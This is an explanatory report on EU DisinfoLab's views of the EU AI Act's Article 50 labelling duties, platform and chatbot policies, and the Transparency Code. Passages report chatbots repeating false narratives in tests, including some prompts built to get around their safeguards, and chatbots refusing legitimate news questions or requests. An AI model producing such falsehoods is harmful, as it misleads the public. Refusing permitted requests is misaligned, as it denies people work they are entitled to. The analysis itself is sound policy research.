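# EU DisinfoLab on the EU AI Act and the Labelling of AI-Generated Content

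## EU DisinfoLab and the AI Act's disclosure rules

EU DisinfoLab is a non-profit association under Belgian law, based in Brussels, that studies disinformation and argues for European policy against it. The laws it comments on include the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 requires the makers and professional users of certain AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content.

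The organisation has worked in the field since 2017. According to LobbyFacts' *EU DisinfoLab*, in February 2018 it joined the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of bodies that seek to influence EU institutions. It runs an annual conference, webinars and a newsletter for researchers, journalists and officials, and keeps online "hubs" that gather material by subject, including one on AI. It also publishes research, including studies of how platforms treat AI-made content, and makes policy recommendations to the EU and its member states.

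EU DisinfoLab's public profile says that funding must fit its mission and must not compromise its work, but it names no donors. The philanthropic funder Luminate lists three grants totalling US$307,000 on its grant page, *EU DisinfoLab*: $52,000 for the 2022 conference, $55,000 for project work in 2023, and $200,000 for a 21-month term starting in 2024. EU research money probably matters too, since the organisation's introductory booklet carries grant notices for two EU-funded projects, ATHENA, on foreign information manipulation, and veraAI, on AI tools against disinformation. EU DisinfoLab also has a stake in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. In *The democratic news ecosystem needs adequate funding*, it argues that American philanthropy is shrinking and platforms' contributions have dried up, and it wants the budget to support groups in its field.

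In that booklet, Sessa, Miguel Serrano and colleagues define disinformation as the creation, presentation and spread of "verifiably false or misleading information" to deceive the public, for economic gain or political purposes. They exclude people who pass on an untruth by mistake, and they reject the idea that a claim becomes disinformation because a government or the European Parliament disagrees with it. Their definition depends on falsity and intent, whereas Article 50 depends on how the content was made. The article therefore requires a company to label a realistic AI-made avatar of its own chief executive thanking the staff, but it doesn't cover a good deal of disinformation, such as lies typed by hand.

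### The position on the AI Act

On its advocacy page, EU DisinfoLab wants regulators to be strict in enforcing the AI Act's bans on manipulative systems. It asks for strong safeguards around high-risk applications, which are uses in areas such as hiring or policing that face the Act's heaviest requirements short of a ban. It also wants the Act's transparency duties for AI-made and AI-altered content applied consistently. It worries that the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments to simplify EU digital laws, will weaken oversight before the Act is fully in place.

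These bans are probably those in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), the two provisions of the Act that Sessa and colleagues single out in their chapter on AI. The first covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation. Both apply only when the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The booklet's list of useful legal tools does not mention Article 50.

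EU DisinfoLab's view of Article 50 depends on the word "consistently", which could mean the same standard in every member state, for every company, or both. On the same page, the organisation complains that many member states lack the national bodies to enforce the Act, which suggests that it means at least consistency across member states.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement in December 2023 and adopted the text in spring 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha recounts in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Only providers of generative systems already on the market by then had longer, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking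 duty, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. Deepfakes made before August 2026 do not have to be labelled retroactively.

### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the article as it has stood since 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the main guide to applying it. The Guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

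**Article 50(1)** requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents, to design them so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission counts AI bots on social networks among the systems covered, so a firm that supplies bots to argue with voters in comment threads must build in this disclosure.

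**Article 50(2)** requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that others can detect it as AI-made. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take cost and the state of the art into account. A provider could hide a watermark in the pixels, attach signed metadata to the file, or combine techniques. The Commission interprets the duty as also requiring providers to make a means of detection available, with results that a person can read. The duty does not cover standard editing or changes that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Spell-checking and translation are therefore exempt, but summarising a text, swapping a face or synthesising a real person's voice requires marking.

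Article 50(3) covers systems that use biometric data to infer emotions or sort people into categories, so it has little to do with synthetic content. Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to such a system.

**Article 50(4)** places the labelling duty on deployers. Its first subparagraph requires them to disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated. The Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented but realistic protest counts but an elephant driving a car does not. A deployer's good intentions make no difference. Deployers must also consider who will foreseeably see the content, including children and elderly people whom it might fool more easily.

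The second subparagraph requires deployers to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or the courts, has been generated or manipulated by AI. A chatbot's news summary counts as published if it appears on a newspaper's website, but not if only the person who asked for it can see it.

**Article 50(5)** requires notice under all four duties to be clear and distinguishable, to be given no later than each person's first interaction or exposure, and to comply with existing accessibility law. The timing rule applies even if other people have already seen the content. A notice in the terms of use or behind layers of menus does not meet these requirements. Neither does disclosure only in a film's end credits, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026).

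The remaining two paragraphs preserve other legal duties and provide for codes of practice, the basis for the voluntary Transparency Code of June 2026.

Marking and labelling are different, although everyday English uses the words interchangeably. A mark is meant for software; it may be invisible, and detecting it takes a tool, whereas viewers must be able to see or hear a label without one. The European Commission therefore says that a deployer cannot count the provider's watermark as its own disclosure.

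### Satire, edited text and private use

Each of the four duties gives way to certain lawful uses of AI against crime. Three other exceptions matter more for public debate.

If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission reads these categories strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to its audience. If a clip is both informative and creative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. This protects openly absurd political humour fairly well, but gives less protection to deadpan satire, which works by looking real for a moment.

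Public-interest text needs no label if a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publication. According to the Commission, the review must deal with substance and include fact-checking, and the publisher should make contact details for the responsible person or function easy to find. The exception no longer applies if someone then has an AI system substantially rework the approved text. Deepfakes have no equivalent exception, so a newspaper can omit the label from an AI-written article that its editor has checked but not from a deepfake the same editor has approved.

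The exclusion for purely personal, non-professional activity is the widest of the three. The Commission's examples include individuals who, in a personal capacity, make deepfakes and spread them on social media. Activity becomes professional if it brings regular economic gain or is done on behalf of a professional deployer. An ordinary user who makes a political deepfake with a free app therefore has no duty under the Act to label it, though the app's provider must still mark the output.

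### Where the Digital Services Act takes over

An online platform that only carries content made by others is not a deployer, and Article 50 places no obligations on it. In its guidelines, the European Commission "strongly encouraged" such companies to preserve marks and labels, but guidelines cannot require them to do so.

Platforms' duties come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online services handle content and the risks they create. Its Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and civic debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent marking of images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic as one possible measure. This covers more than the AI Act does because it includes fakes made with any tool, even ordinary editing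 software, but it is also weaker because platforms may choose other measures from the list. The provider's machine-readable mark is meant to connect the two laws, since a platform that can read it can add its own visible notice.

The duties depend on a company's role, and one company can have several roles. A social network that offers its users an image generator may also be the provider of that generator. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to EU DisinfoLab's policy updates, so OpenAI will have the DSA's risk duties as well as a provider's duties under Article 50.

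### An example: a party's video of a rival

Suppose a political party uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of a rival leader announcing pension cuts she never proposed. The party posts it on its own website and on a very large social network.

The company behind the generator is the provider. Under Article 50(2), it must ensure that the clip carries a machine-readable mark and that anyone has the means to check it. If the party's staff gave their instructions through a chat window, Article 50(1) also covers that exchange, unless it was obvious to them that they were talking to a machine.

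The party is the deployer, and the employee who typed the prompt is not a separate deployer. The European Commission gives an AI-made video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech as an example of a deepfake, so the first subparagraph of Article 50(4) requires a label. Under Article 50(5), viewers must be able to notice the label when they first see the clip. If many are likely to start watching partway through, the label should appear again where possible. The party may use the network's labelling tool for the copy posted there if the resulting label is clear enough, but it needs another label for the copy on its website.

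The duty would change if the facts were slightly different. If the party had only commissioned an advertising agency, with no say over whether or how the agency used AI, the agency would be the deployer. If the clip showed the rival feeding pension books to a shredder in a plainly comic scene, the lighter rule for satire would probably apply. If the party also published an AI-written article about the supposed cuts, the second subparagraph of Article 50(4) would require a label on the text, unless someone had properly checked it and the party took editorial responsibility.

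The label only has to disclose that AI generated or altered the clip. Article 50 does not require the party to say that the rival never announced any cuts. A correct label also does not make the clip lawful, because defamation and other rules still apply.

The network has no duty under Article 50 for a clip it only hosts. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, it must address the risk that such material poses to elections, and a visible notice is one way to do so. Those articles matter most when the clip comes from someone with no duty to label it, such as a supporter who makes a similar video at home, on nobody's instructions, and posts it from a private account.

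## What EU DisinfoLab published while the Act was negotiated

EU DisinfoLab said little publicly about the AI Act while the EU institutions were negotiating it, from April 2021 to spring 2024. No response from it to a European Commission consultation on the Act appears to be public, nor do any amendments it proposed. Its advocacy page links to position papers on other laws, but to none on the Act from this period. The organisation may have talked to officials privately or answered a consultation without advertising it, but nothing public shows what it would have asked for.

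### Joint letters and newsletters

EU DisinfoLab also did not sign three large joint letters on the Act. The first, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), came from 114 civil society organisations. They wanted the EU to be able to add new kinds of system to Article 52, the draft of what is now Article 50, and to extend its notices to every high-risk system. They also wanted to remove the harm requirement from the bans on manipulative systems. This would have made the strict enforcement that EU DisinfoLab now demands much easier, but the adopted Act kept a harm test.

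In July 2023 another coalition letter, Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, asked for clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller firms building on their systems would not bear most of the burden. That September, Access Now's *Joint statement* opposed a change that would have let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. Neither letter asked for anything on deepfakes, so EU DisinfoLab may have thought them outside its field, though the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which also researches disinformation, signed both.

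EU DisinfoLab's fortnightly newsletter followed AI closely but hardly covered the AI Act. *Disinfo Update 18/04/2023* (2023) carried an item on Bard, then Google's chatbot, which had produced misinformation on 78 of 100 false narratives in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The issue's policy section covered the DSA and the European Media Freedom Act but not the AI Act.

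The next issue had three news items about AI, including one on a German magazine's AI-generated "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher. EU DisinfoLab also reported more hoaxes made with generative AI in Germany, based on its own monitoring. It covered the AI Act in two sentences, reporting that members of the European Parliament had reached a provisional agreement and when they would vote. It did not comment on what they had agreed.

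### The campaign against a media exemption

The same issue had a much longer and more critical item on the European Media Freedom Act. EU DisinfoLab objected to what it calls the "media exemption", special protection for media outlets when platforms want to restrict or remove their content. It had already campaigned against such a rule in the DSA.

When the idea returned in the Media Freedom Act, EU DisinfoLab published one statement on the Commission's proposal and another on the article containing the idea, Article 17 in the draft and Article 18 in the adopted law. In its newsletter, it warned that the article could keep fact-checkers' labels off outlets that spread disinformation. It pointed to Slovenia, where Domen Savic had shown that anti-vaccine outlets could register as legitimate media and benefit from the protection.

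The exemption became law anyway. EU DisinfoLab then took part in the consultation on the Commission's guidelines for Article 18. It proposed that national authorities automatically receive some of the declarations outlets make under the article, so that they could check them, but the Commission left the proposal out of the guidelines.

The organisation was able to run a legislative campaign, and did so in the same years. It probably treated the two laws differently because the exemption would have slowed platforms' action against false content, whereas the AI Act's transparency article added a duty that EU DisinfoLab had little reason to oppose.

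### Five platforms' rules on AI-made misinformation

EU DisinfoLab's main work on AI in this period was about companies' own rules. In the factsheet *Platforms’ policies on AI-manipulated and generated misinformation*, its researcher Raquel Miguel (2023) compared how Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X dealt with AI-made or AI-altered content that could mislead people. EU DisinfoLab published the factsheet in September 2023 and updated it in December 2023 and June 2024.

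On 5 June 2023, a few months before the first version, Commission vice-president Věra Jourová pressed the 44 signatories of the voluntary Disinformation Code to detect AI-generated photos, videos and text and label them "now — immediately", as Birchard reported in *AI content* (2023). Companies faced no sanction for ignoring the request, and Twitter, now X, had left the Code in May. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, doubted that firms could detect AI content in real time and expected results "far from 100%".

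Miguel used a template that EU DisinfoLab had already applied to misinformation about elections, health and climate change. It covers how each platform defines the content, who moderates it, and which of five measures the platform can take: labelling the content, showing it to fewer people, cutting off advertising income, penalising the account, or removing the content. It also separates ordinary posts from advertisements. Where possible, Miguel copied the platforms' own wording.

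The comparison covers written rules, so it can't show how often platforms applied them. Its summary table marks all five platforms for both labelling and removal, but a platform got a mark even if only its general misinformation policy applied. Instagram has both marks in the first version, although its rules did not mention AI then.

The table below gives the main rules that Miguel recorded and the later changes.

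| Platform | September 2023 | New in December 2023 | New in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Removes AI-made video that passes as authentic; labels other altered media that fact-checkers rate false | Advertisers must disclose realistic altered content in political and social-issue ads | "Made with AI" labels; from July, no removal under the manipulated-video policy alone |
| Instagram | General rules on false information, with labels based on fact-checkers' ratings | Same advertising rule as Facebook | Same labels as Facebook |
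| YouTube | Removes doctored content that misleads users and risks serious harm | Creators must disclose realistic synthetic content; more prominent labels on sensitive topics | Tool for making the disclosure |
| TikTok | Users must disclose realistic synthetic media; bans some likenesses of real people | No major change | Automatic labels on AI content uploaded from other platforms |
| X | Labels or restricts deceptive media likely to cause confusion or harm; removes the most serious cases | No change | No change |

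The platforms' definitions differed a good deal in the first version. Only Facebook and TikTok directly mentioned artificial intelligence in their policies against disinformation, while TikTok and X used the term "synthetic media". Most rules covered manipulated content, meaning real material that someone had doctored, but generative AI can also produce entirely new scenes. Miguel thought newly generated content needed separate treatment.

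The platforms' rules on synthetic content referred mainly to images and video, even though Jourová had asked for labels on text too. By June 2024 some policies had begun to mention audio, but Miguel still found little on text.

The platforms mostly decided what to remove by judging how likely it was to mislead or cause harm. Miguel considered the risk of misleading people a subjective test, which uploaders could exploit by claiming that a fake was satire. TikTok's rules depended less on that judgement. They banned synthetic likenesses of children and private adults, even when labelled. They allowed likenesses of public figures in some artistic and educational contexts, but not in political endorsements.

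The December version was somewhat less critical of the platforms. In September, Miguel had found that only three had updated their misinformation policies that year, and had criticised a "lack" of specific rules on AI. By December all five had made some update, and Miguel instead criticised the rules' "limited scope". Meta, for example, had addressed AI almost entirely in its political advertising rules.

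The platforms moved further towards labelling in 2024. In February, all five signed a voluntary pledge to combat deceptive election deepfakes (Miguel, 2024). TikTok and Google also joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group with a standard for recording where a file came from and how it was made. Companies say they rely on this standard when they label uploads themselves.

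Meta made the most important change. Until July 2024, it removed some AI-made videos because they were likely to mislead. From then on, it would remove such videos only if they broke another rule, such as the one against interfering with voting. Others would stay up, perhaps with a label and a lower place in the feed. Miguel called this a possible step backwards, and that July she argued in more detail against relying on labels.

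These platform rules are no longer current. Article 50 has since begun to apply, and in November 2026 the Commission consulted on revised election guidelines for very large platforms, which include guidance on generative AI. EU DisinfoLab noted that respondents had only 13 days to reply.

### What the factsheet recommended

The recommendations at the end of the December version are mainly for platforms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had written new health policies and worked with medical experts. Miguel wanted them to take a similar approach to generative AI, including working with outside AI specialists and creating their own information resources on it.

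Two other recommendations concern regulation. One is to create a framework for assessing the risks of AI-generated content under the DSA, to guide the assessments and make them less arbitrary. The Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 partly met this recommendation by advising very large platforms to label deepfakes clearly and adapt their terms to generative AI. The guidelines were not binding, however, and Miguel later pointed out that some of the platforms' measures predated them.

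The other is for stronger and clearer rules on who is responsible for AI-made content, including ordinary users. In the 2023 versions, Miguel did not propose how to divide that responsibility, but in June 2024 asked platforms to take some of it "instead of passing the burden to users and the AI industry".

Miguel gave the AI Act one paragraph, under the heading "Action needed before AI Act comes into force". It mentions the draft duties for deepfakes and chatbots in Article 52 and the Parliament's amendments on foundation models, roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Miguel did not ask the negotiators to change either, but argued that the law would take time and that bad actors could use the gaps if platforms waited for it.

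Miguel also wrote that the labelling duties platforms placed on users were in line with those planned in the AI Act, but this is only partly true of the Act as adopted. TikTok's rule covered anyone who posted a realistic synthetic video, whereas Article 50 exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. TikTok's rule was stricter for those users, which is a good reason to keep studying platform rules now that the Act applies.

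### Eleven chatbots' terms of service

EU DisinfoLab's closest work on general-purpose AI, *Terms of (dis)service*, came out in February 2025, after the Act had entered into force. In it, Maria Giovanna Sessa compared the public rules of 11 leading chatbots. She took the selection from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tests chatbots for false claims.

Sessa looked for explicit references to misinformation and for bans on related conduct, such as scams and impersonation. She also compared how the companies moderate content, how users can report it, and what happens to those who break the rules. Like the platform factsheet, the study was based on published documents. Sessa warned that it might have gaps because some documents were hard to find or unclear.

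Some of the chatbots' terms did not mention misinformation, and those that did rarely defined it. Companies listed warnings, suspensions and terminations as penalties without explaining how they differed, how long suspensions lasted or who imposed them. Their strictest bans were mostly on hate speech.

Several companies described a mix of automated and human review, but none disclosed how many moderators it had, where they worked, which languages they covered or how quickly they acted. Reporting channels prioritised security flaws over harmful content. The terms covered users' obligations in detail and the companies' own much less thoroughly, and most made users responsible for checking the chatbot's answers.

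Later research supports parts of this. Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025, and found that their restrictions still varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, found that generative AI services' terms make users wholly responsible for what they enter, including whether it infringes copyright.

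Sessa's conclusions mostly diagnose the problem. They explicitly call for "solid policies" to prevent chatbots from spreading misinformation, but don't propose wording or minimum standards. Sessa pointed out that the DSA obliges platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it. That duty is of little help against misinformation, because false statements are often legal. The DSA's risk duties are more useful because they also cover lawful content, but they start to apply to ChatGPT only four months after its designation.

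Sessa also feared that things would get worse as companies dismantled safety policies and moderation teams. She cited xAI's "Unhinged Mode" for Grok-2, which the company described as offensive, and OpenAI's removal of some content warnings from ChatGPT.

NewsGuard's test results moved in the direction she feared. The share of chatbot answers on news topics that contained false information rose from 18% to 35% in a year, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). But weaker policies may not be the cause. In 2024 most chatbots refused many questions about news and politics, and a chatbot that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong. The rate also didn't rise for every chatbot. It went from 7% to 17% for Google's Gemini but did not change for Anthropic's Claude. Some of the prompts were attempts to get around the chatbots' safeguards, so the figures don't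 measure how often an ordinary user would see a false answer.

### The free-expression objection

Firmer bans on misinformation could also block lawful speech. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, of the research group The Future of Free Speech, treats AI companies' usage policies as a private form of speech regulation. He tests them against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. The article protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions only if they are set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate to that aim.

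Calvet-Bademunt turned these requirements into criteria companies could use when drafting their rules, and applied them to eight leading providers' policies as they stood on 21 January 2026. He found vague prohibitions and little explanation of the harm they were meant to prevent. The companies also rarely considered milder measures than a ban.

Calvet-Bademunt and EU DisinfoLab agree that the rules are too vague. Miguel worries that this lets a deceiver escape them by calling a fake satire, while Calvet-Bademunt worries that it lets a company refuse a legitimate request, perhaps from a student who wants the best case for a discredited medical theory in order to rebut it.

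A precise definition would help with both problems. *Terms of (dis)service* is about misinformation, which usually includes honest mistakes, so a ban that broad would cover people who are sincerely wrong. Limiting the ban to disinformation as EU DisinfoLab defines it would protect them. But a chatbot usually has only the prompt as evidence, and a propagandist can type the same prompt as the student.

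A chatbot's refusal is less serious than a state ban, because the treaty binds states rather than companies and a user who is refused can still write the text without the chatbot. Refusals matter more, though, as people come to depend on a few chatbots for information and writing. EU DisinfoLab seems less worried about excessive moderation in general. In its campaign against the media exemption, it argued that there was little evidence that arbitrary moderation of media content was a significant problem in practice.

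## Why it holds that labelling is not enough

EU DisinfoLab's case against relying on labels rests mainly on one short article, which Miguel (2024) wrote for the veraAI project to accompany the June 2024 version of the factsheet on platforms' rules. Miguel found that most of the measures platforms had announced that year were minor changes to existing policies.

The article ends with four criticisms. Labels don't deal with every risk, so they should complement other moderation and not rule out harsher action against harmful content. Platforms overlook AI-generated text, and their criteria for adding a label are sometimes unclear. They also leave most of the work to users and AI companies, and make little effort to detect AI content themselves.

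EU law now overlaps with some of this, but that doesn't show that the article influenced it. Legislators had already adopted the AI Act when the article came out. The European Commission's guidelines and the Transparency Code followed two years later, and neither cites the article. Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the group that drafted the Code's rules for providers, had given a webinar for EU DisinfoLab four days before the article appeared, according to the organisation's *AI Disinfo Hub*. This suggests she had contact with the organisation, but doesn't show that the article influenced the Code.

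### From mark to label under the Transparency Code

Article 50 does not specify how companies should mark and label content. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, sets out separate measures for providers and deployers, and distinguishes signatories' mandatory measures from optional ones.

A provider that signs must normally mark images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs with both an invisible watermark and metadata that is digitally signed to reveal tampering. The drafters require both because they think no single technique is good enough yet. For example, a screenshot usually does not preserve the metadata, but the marking as a whole must survive screenshots, cropping, compression and filming of the screen, as far as is technically feasible.

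Signatories must also try to preserve metadata marks on content fed into their systems, and their terms must forbid users from removing the marks. Providers of open-source systems only have to recommend this in their documentation.

The provider must then offer a free tool that checks for each of its marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but they may never charge fact-checkers, researchers or civil society organisations. EU DisinfoLab should therefore get unlimited free access.

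A watermark detector usually recognises only one company's watermark, so someone with a suspicious clip may have to try several. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together, perhaps through a shared detector or a "signpost" in the content that shows which tool to use. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, remains optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

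The deployer adds the label that people see. It can use a free EU icon or its own, as long as the main element is the capital letters "AI". One version of the EU icon adds the word "generated" and another adds "modified", because people in user tests in several member states found icons with such text clearer.

Viewers must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. It could go in the top right corner of an image. In a video, it must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals. Audio must begin with a short spoken notice. For satire and other creative works, the deployer may put the label beside the picture or, at an exhibition, on the entrance ticket.

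### Labels and stronger moderation

Miguel's first criticism was mainly about Meta's decision to label more AI-made videos and remove fewer. She doubted that Meta's remaining grounds for removal covered all the harm these videos could do.

The best argument for Meta's approach is that a label lets people see lawful content and judge it for themselves, whereas removal requires the company to decide what is misleading. Warnings on content that fact-checkers have rated false also generally make people less likely to believe or share it.

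Bontcheva and colleagues say that an AI label is meant to disclose artificial origin, not to indicate whether the content is trustworthy. A realistic but harmless advertisement and a fabricated speech by a minister can therefore carry the same icon.

People may also react to a video they know is fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that deepfakes influenced even participants who believed the warning and knew the video was fake. The researchers could not rule out that the way they framed the task contributed to this result.

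Another experiment tested fact-checks, which give viewers more information than an AI label does. The fact-checks made participants less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not undo the damage to the politicians' reputations, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. Seeing a video twice made the damage worse among American participants. The negative feelings had mostly faded by the end of the week, so a deepfake would probably matter most just before a vote.

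EU law supports Miguel's criticism where the content is illegal. The European Commission points out that a label does not make such content lawful and that hosting services must still process reports about it. The law requires less for videos that are deceptive but legal. Article 50 requires only disclosure, and the measures that very large platforms choose under the DSA need only be reasonable, proportionate and effective. A platform could therefore keep a policy like Meta's unless regulators found that labels did too little to reduce the risk.

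### AI-generated text

Miguel thought ignoring text could be negligent, especially since OpenAI had recently disclosed that covert influence operations were using its tools to write text.

Text may need a special rule because it can be as convincing as video. One could object that a paragraph offers only someone's word, while a realistic video seems to prove that something happened, and that a false paragraph is just as false if a person wrote it. But in *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 people in the United States different forms of disinformation on two topics. On the disappearance of flight MH370, participants found text as credible as AI-generated or video disinformation, although the results differed for the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

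The International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body, considers text the bigger threat. It reviewed 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants. According to EU DisinfoLab, the panel found that people now often see false AI-generated text as more credible than true information.

A harder objection for Miguel is that labelling text may achieve little. The panel also found that AI labels had inconsistent effects that depended on their design. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports on a study with a similar result. If labels on text generally have so little effect, finding and removing the accounts behind an influence operation would help more than extending labelling rules to the text they post.

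Article 50's marking and labelling duties both cover text, but the Code's marking rules are weaker for text than for video. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) doesn't need even a watermark, so many social media posts and comments are exempt.

Providers may also restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, including fact-checkers and civil society groups, because the results can be misleading. Software that looks for signs of AI writing is not a reliable substitute. The Decoder reports in *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* that three such detectors tested by the research group Epoch AI caught text from simple prompts almost every time but missed imitations of an author's style far more often.

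When public-interest text needs a label, the Code's signatories can put it near the headline or at the top, and can label only the part that AI wrote or altered. Companies outside the media that rely on the exception for reviewed text must have a policy that identifies who is responsible, but they don't have to record each review. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether anyone checked a particular article.

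The law partly meets Miguel's criticism by giving AI companies and publishers duties that cover text. But she was criticising platforms, which have no comparable rule. The labelling measure in Article 35 of the DSA mentions images, audio and video but not text.

### Criteria for adding a label

Miguel objected, for example, that one of YouTube's criteria for labelling had no clear, objective basis. The company said it might label a video even if the uploader had not, especially if the content could "confuse or mislead people".

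But a flexible standard has some advantages. Whether a clip misleads people depends on its context, and a precise threshold would show deceivers how to stay just below it. The AI Act's own definition of a deepfake also requires judgement.

The European Commission makes it more predictable whether content will be judged a deepfake by listing factors and examples. Deployers should consider how closely the content resembles its subject, what message it conveys, where it will appear and what its audience expects. Photorealism makes content more likely to be a deepfake but is not decisive.

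An AI-altered picture of two real footballers in front of what looks like a stadium is a deepfake, but a film of real actors against an AI-generated prairie is not. Removing a passer-by from the background of a picture may be too minor a change to make it a deepfake, but substantially changing the background of a news photograph could.

This partly answers Miguel's criticism, because regulators can now check deployers' decisions against published criteria. But the criteria don't bind YouTube when it decides whether to label someone else's video. The Code encourages platforms to offer uploaders the EU icon or an equivalent, but it doesn't specify when platforms should add a label on their own initiative.

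### Who has to find AI content

Miguel's last criticism was that platforms relied on others to identify AI content. YouTube asked creators to disclose it, which the technology site The Verge described as an "honour system". Meta relied on creators too, and on signals AI tools left in the file. Miguel warned that content could go unlabelled if neither users nor AI companies identified it.

A good reason to give AI companies the main duty is that they know what their systems produce. A platform has to guess whether an unmarked file is AI-generated, and a wrong guess could discredit genuine footage. Some platforms have also done more since 2024. EBU Spotlight (2026) reported that Meta and TikTok were among the companies that had recently introduced AI content detectors.

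Platforms have often missed AI-generated content that should have been easy to identify. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator, an outlet that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

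The results were somewhat better in March 2026, with every platform except Instagram improving since the first audit. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

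Some of the failures may occur because companies use different signals. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. The Code's requirement that detection tools work together could therefore help a good deal, if platforms use them.

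Both audits took place before Article 50 applied, so they measure voluntary labelling. The second also used only tools from three large companies, and platforms probably do worse with content from obscure tools. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* examined content that was already circulating and found labels on three of the 13 AI-made posts on Instagram (23%), though this is a small sample. On TikTok, long lists of hashtags often hid users' disclosures.

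In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator describes how it and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested the tools after the new duties began to apply. Indicator found tools for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the tools. Companies without a tool were not necessarily in breach, because providers had until December to make existing systems comply.

The law does not address Miguel's fourth criticism. Article 50 places the duties on AI companies and professional users, which is close to the division she objected to. The Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata marks. The DSA may require very large platforms to do more about a particular risk, but it doesn't specifically require them to look for AI content.

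### An unmarked video from an influence operation

Suppose a foreign influence operation makes a realistic video of election officials destroying ballots, using an AI tool that adds no mark. The operation posts the video without a label from anonymous accounts, and thousands of private users repost it because they believe it.

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Maker of the AI tool | Must mark the video and offer a way to detect the mark, if Article 50 covers the tool |
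| Influence operation | Must label the video |
| Private users who repost it | None under the AI Act |
| Very large platform | None under Article 50; must address risks to elections under the DSA |
| Smaller platform | None under Article 50; must process reports of illegal content under the DSA |

The toolmaker may not have broken the law. If it is outside the EU and doesn't offer its tool there, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the tool's output in the EU does not by itself make it subject to Article 50. The article also doesn't cover developers who release only an open-source model or component rather than a complete AI system. If the operation built its own generator from such a model, it could become the provider as well as the deployer, and would then have to mark the propaganda it generated.

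The operation has to label the video whichever tool it used. This applies even if the operation works from abroad, because the European Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as directing it to the EU. But the operation is the least likely to comply, and regulators may never find out who runs it.

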